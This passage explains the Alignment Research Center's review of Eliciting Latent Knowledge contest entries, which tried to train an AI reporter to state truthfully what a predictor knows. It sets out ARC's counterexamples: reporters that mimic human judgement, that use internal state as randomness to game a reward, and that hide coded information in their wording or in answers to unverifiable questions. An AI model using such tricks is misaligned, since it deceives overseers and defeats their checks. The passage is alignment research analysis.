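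The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar idea in its review of contest entries. Some entrants proposed training a model on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators, tagging each judgement with the evaluator's quality, and then asking the model for a judgement of higher quality than any in the data. The simplest way to fit such data may be to model how the trainers produced a judgement with a given tag. Given a tag that the trainers could never have produced, the model might behave badly or treat the tag as an accident. For example, when asked for the judgement of an infallible labeller, it might predict what the trainers' best labeller would say if someone had entered the wrong tag.

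### What correct labels leave undecided

A critic, a second look at influential labels or a good error model can at best make the labels as good as correct ones. The human simulator and the truthful reporter then score equally well again, so something else in the training has to favour the truthful reporter. Many of the contest entries were attempts to provide this.

A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same. One proposal was that trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A truthful reporter earns this reward because its answer changes when the diamond disappears, even if the video stays the same.

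The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. Suppose a person who saw the video would think there was a 90% chance that the diamond is safe and a 10% chance that someone has hacked the camera. The reporter calculates these odds, then uses the predictor's state to pick one of the two stories at random. Its answers vary with that state but contain no information about which story is true. On the easy training cases a person would be certain, so the randomness never changes the answer and the reporter still matches every label. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating the predictor's concepts, this reporter is also simpler than the truthful one.

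Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter only for useful information, judged by how well a second AI could work out the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers. Random answers would make this hard. But a reporter can hide a code in its wording. If "yes" stands for 0 and "it's still there" for 1, a thousand answers about a safe diamond can carry a thousand bits about the predictor without the owner learning anything new.

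The trainers could allow only "yes" and "no" and check that the answers are consistent with one another. To pass unrelated information to the second AI, the reporter would then need questions that it can answer either way without contradicting what people can see. The review's simplest example is a question about what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which the trainers could leave out as irrelevant. But when a person can't rule out tampering, the video doesn't settle "Has someone hacked the camera?" either. The reporter can use its answer to that question to pass the information, and the owner can't tell that the answer isn't about the camera. The Alignment Research Center regarded this as a substantially more pessimistic assumption than its other counterexamples needed, and gave prizes to proposals that failed only under it.
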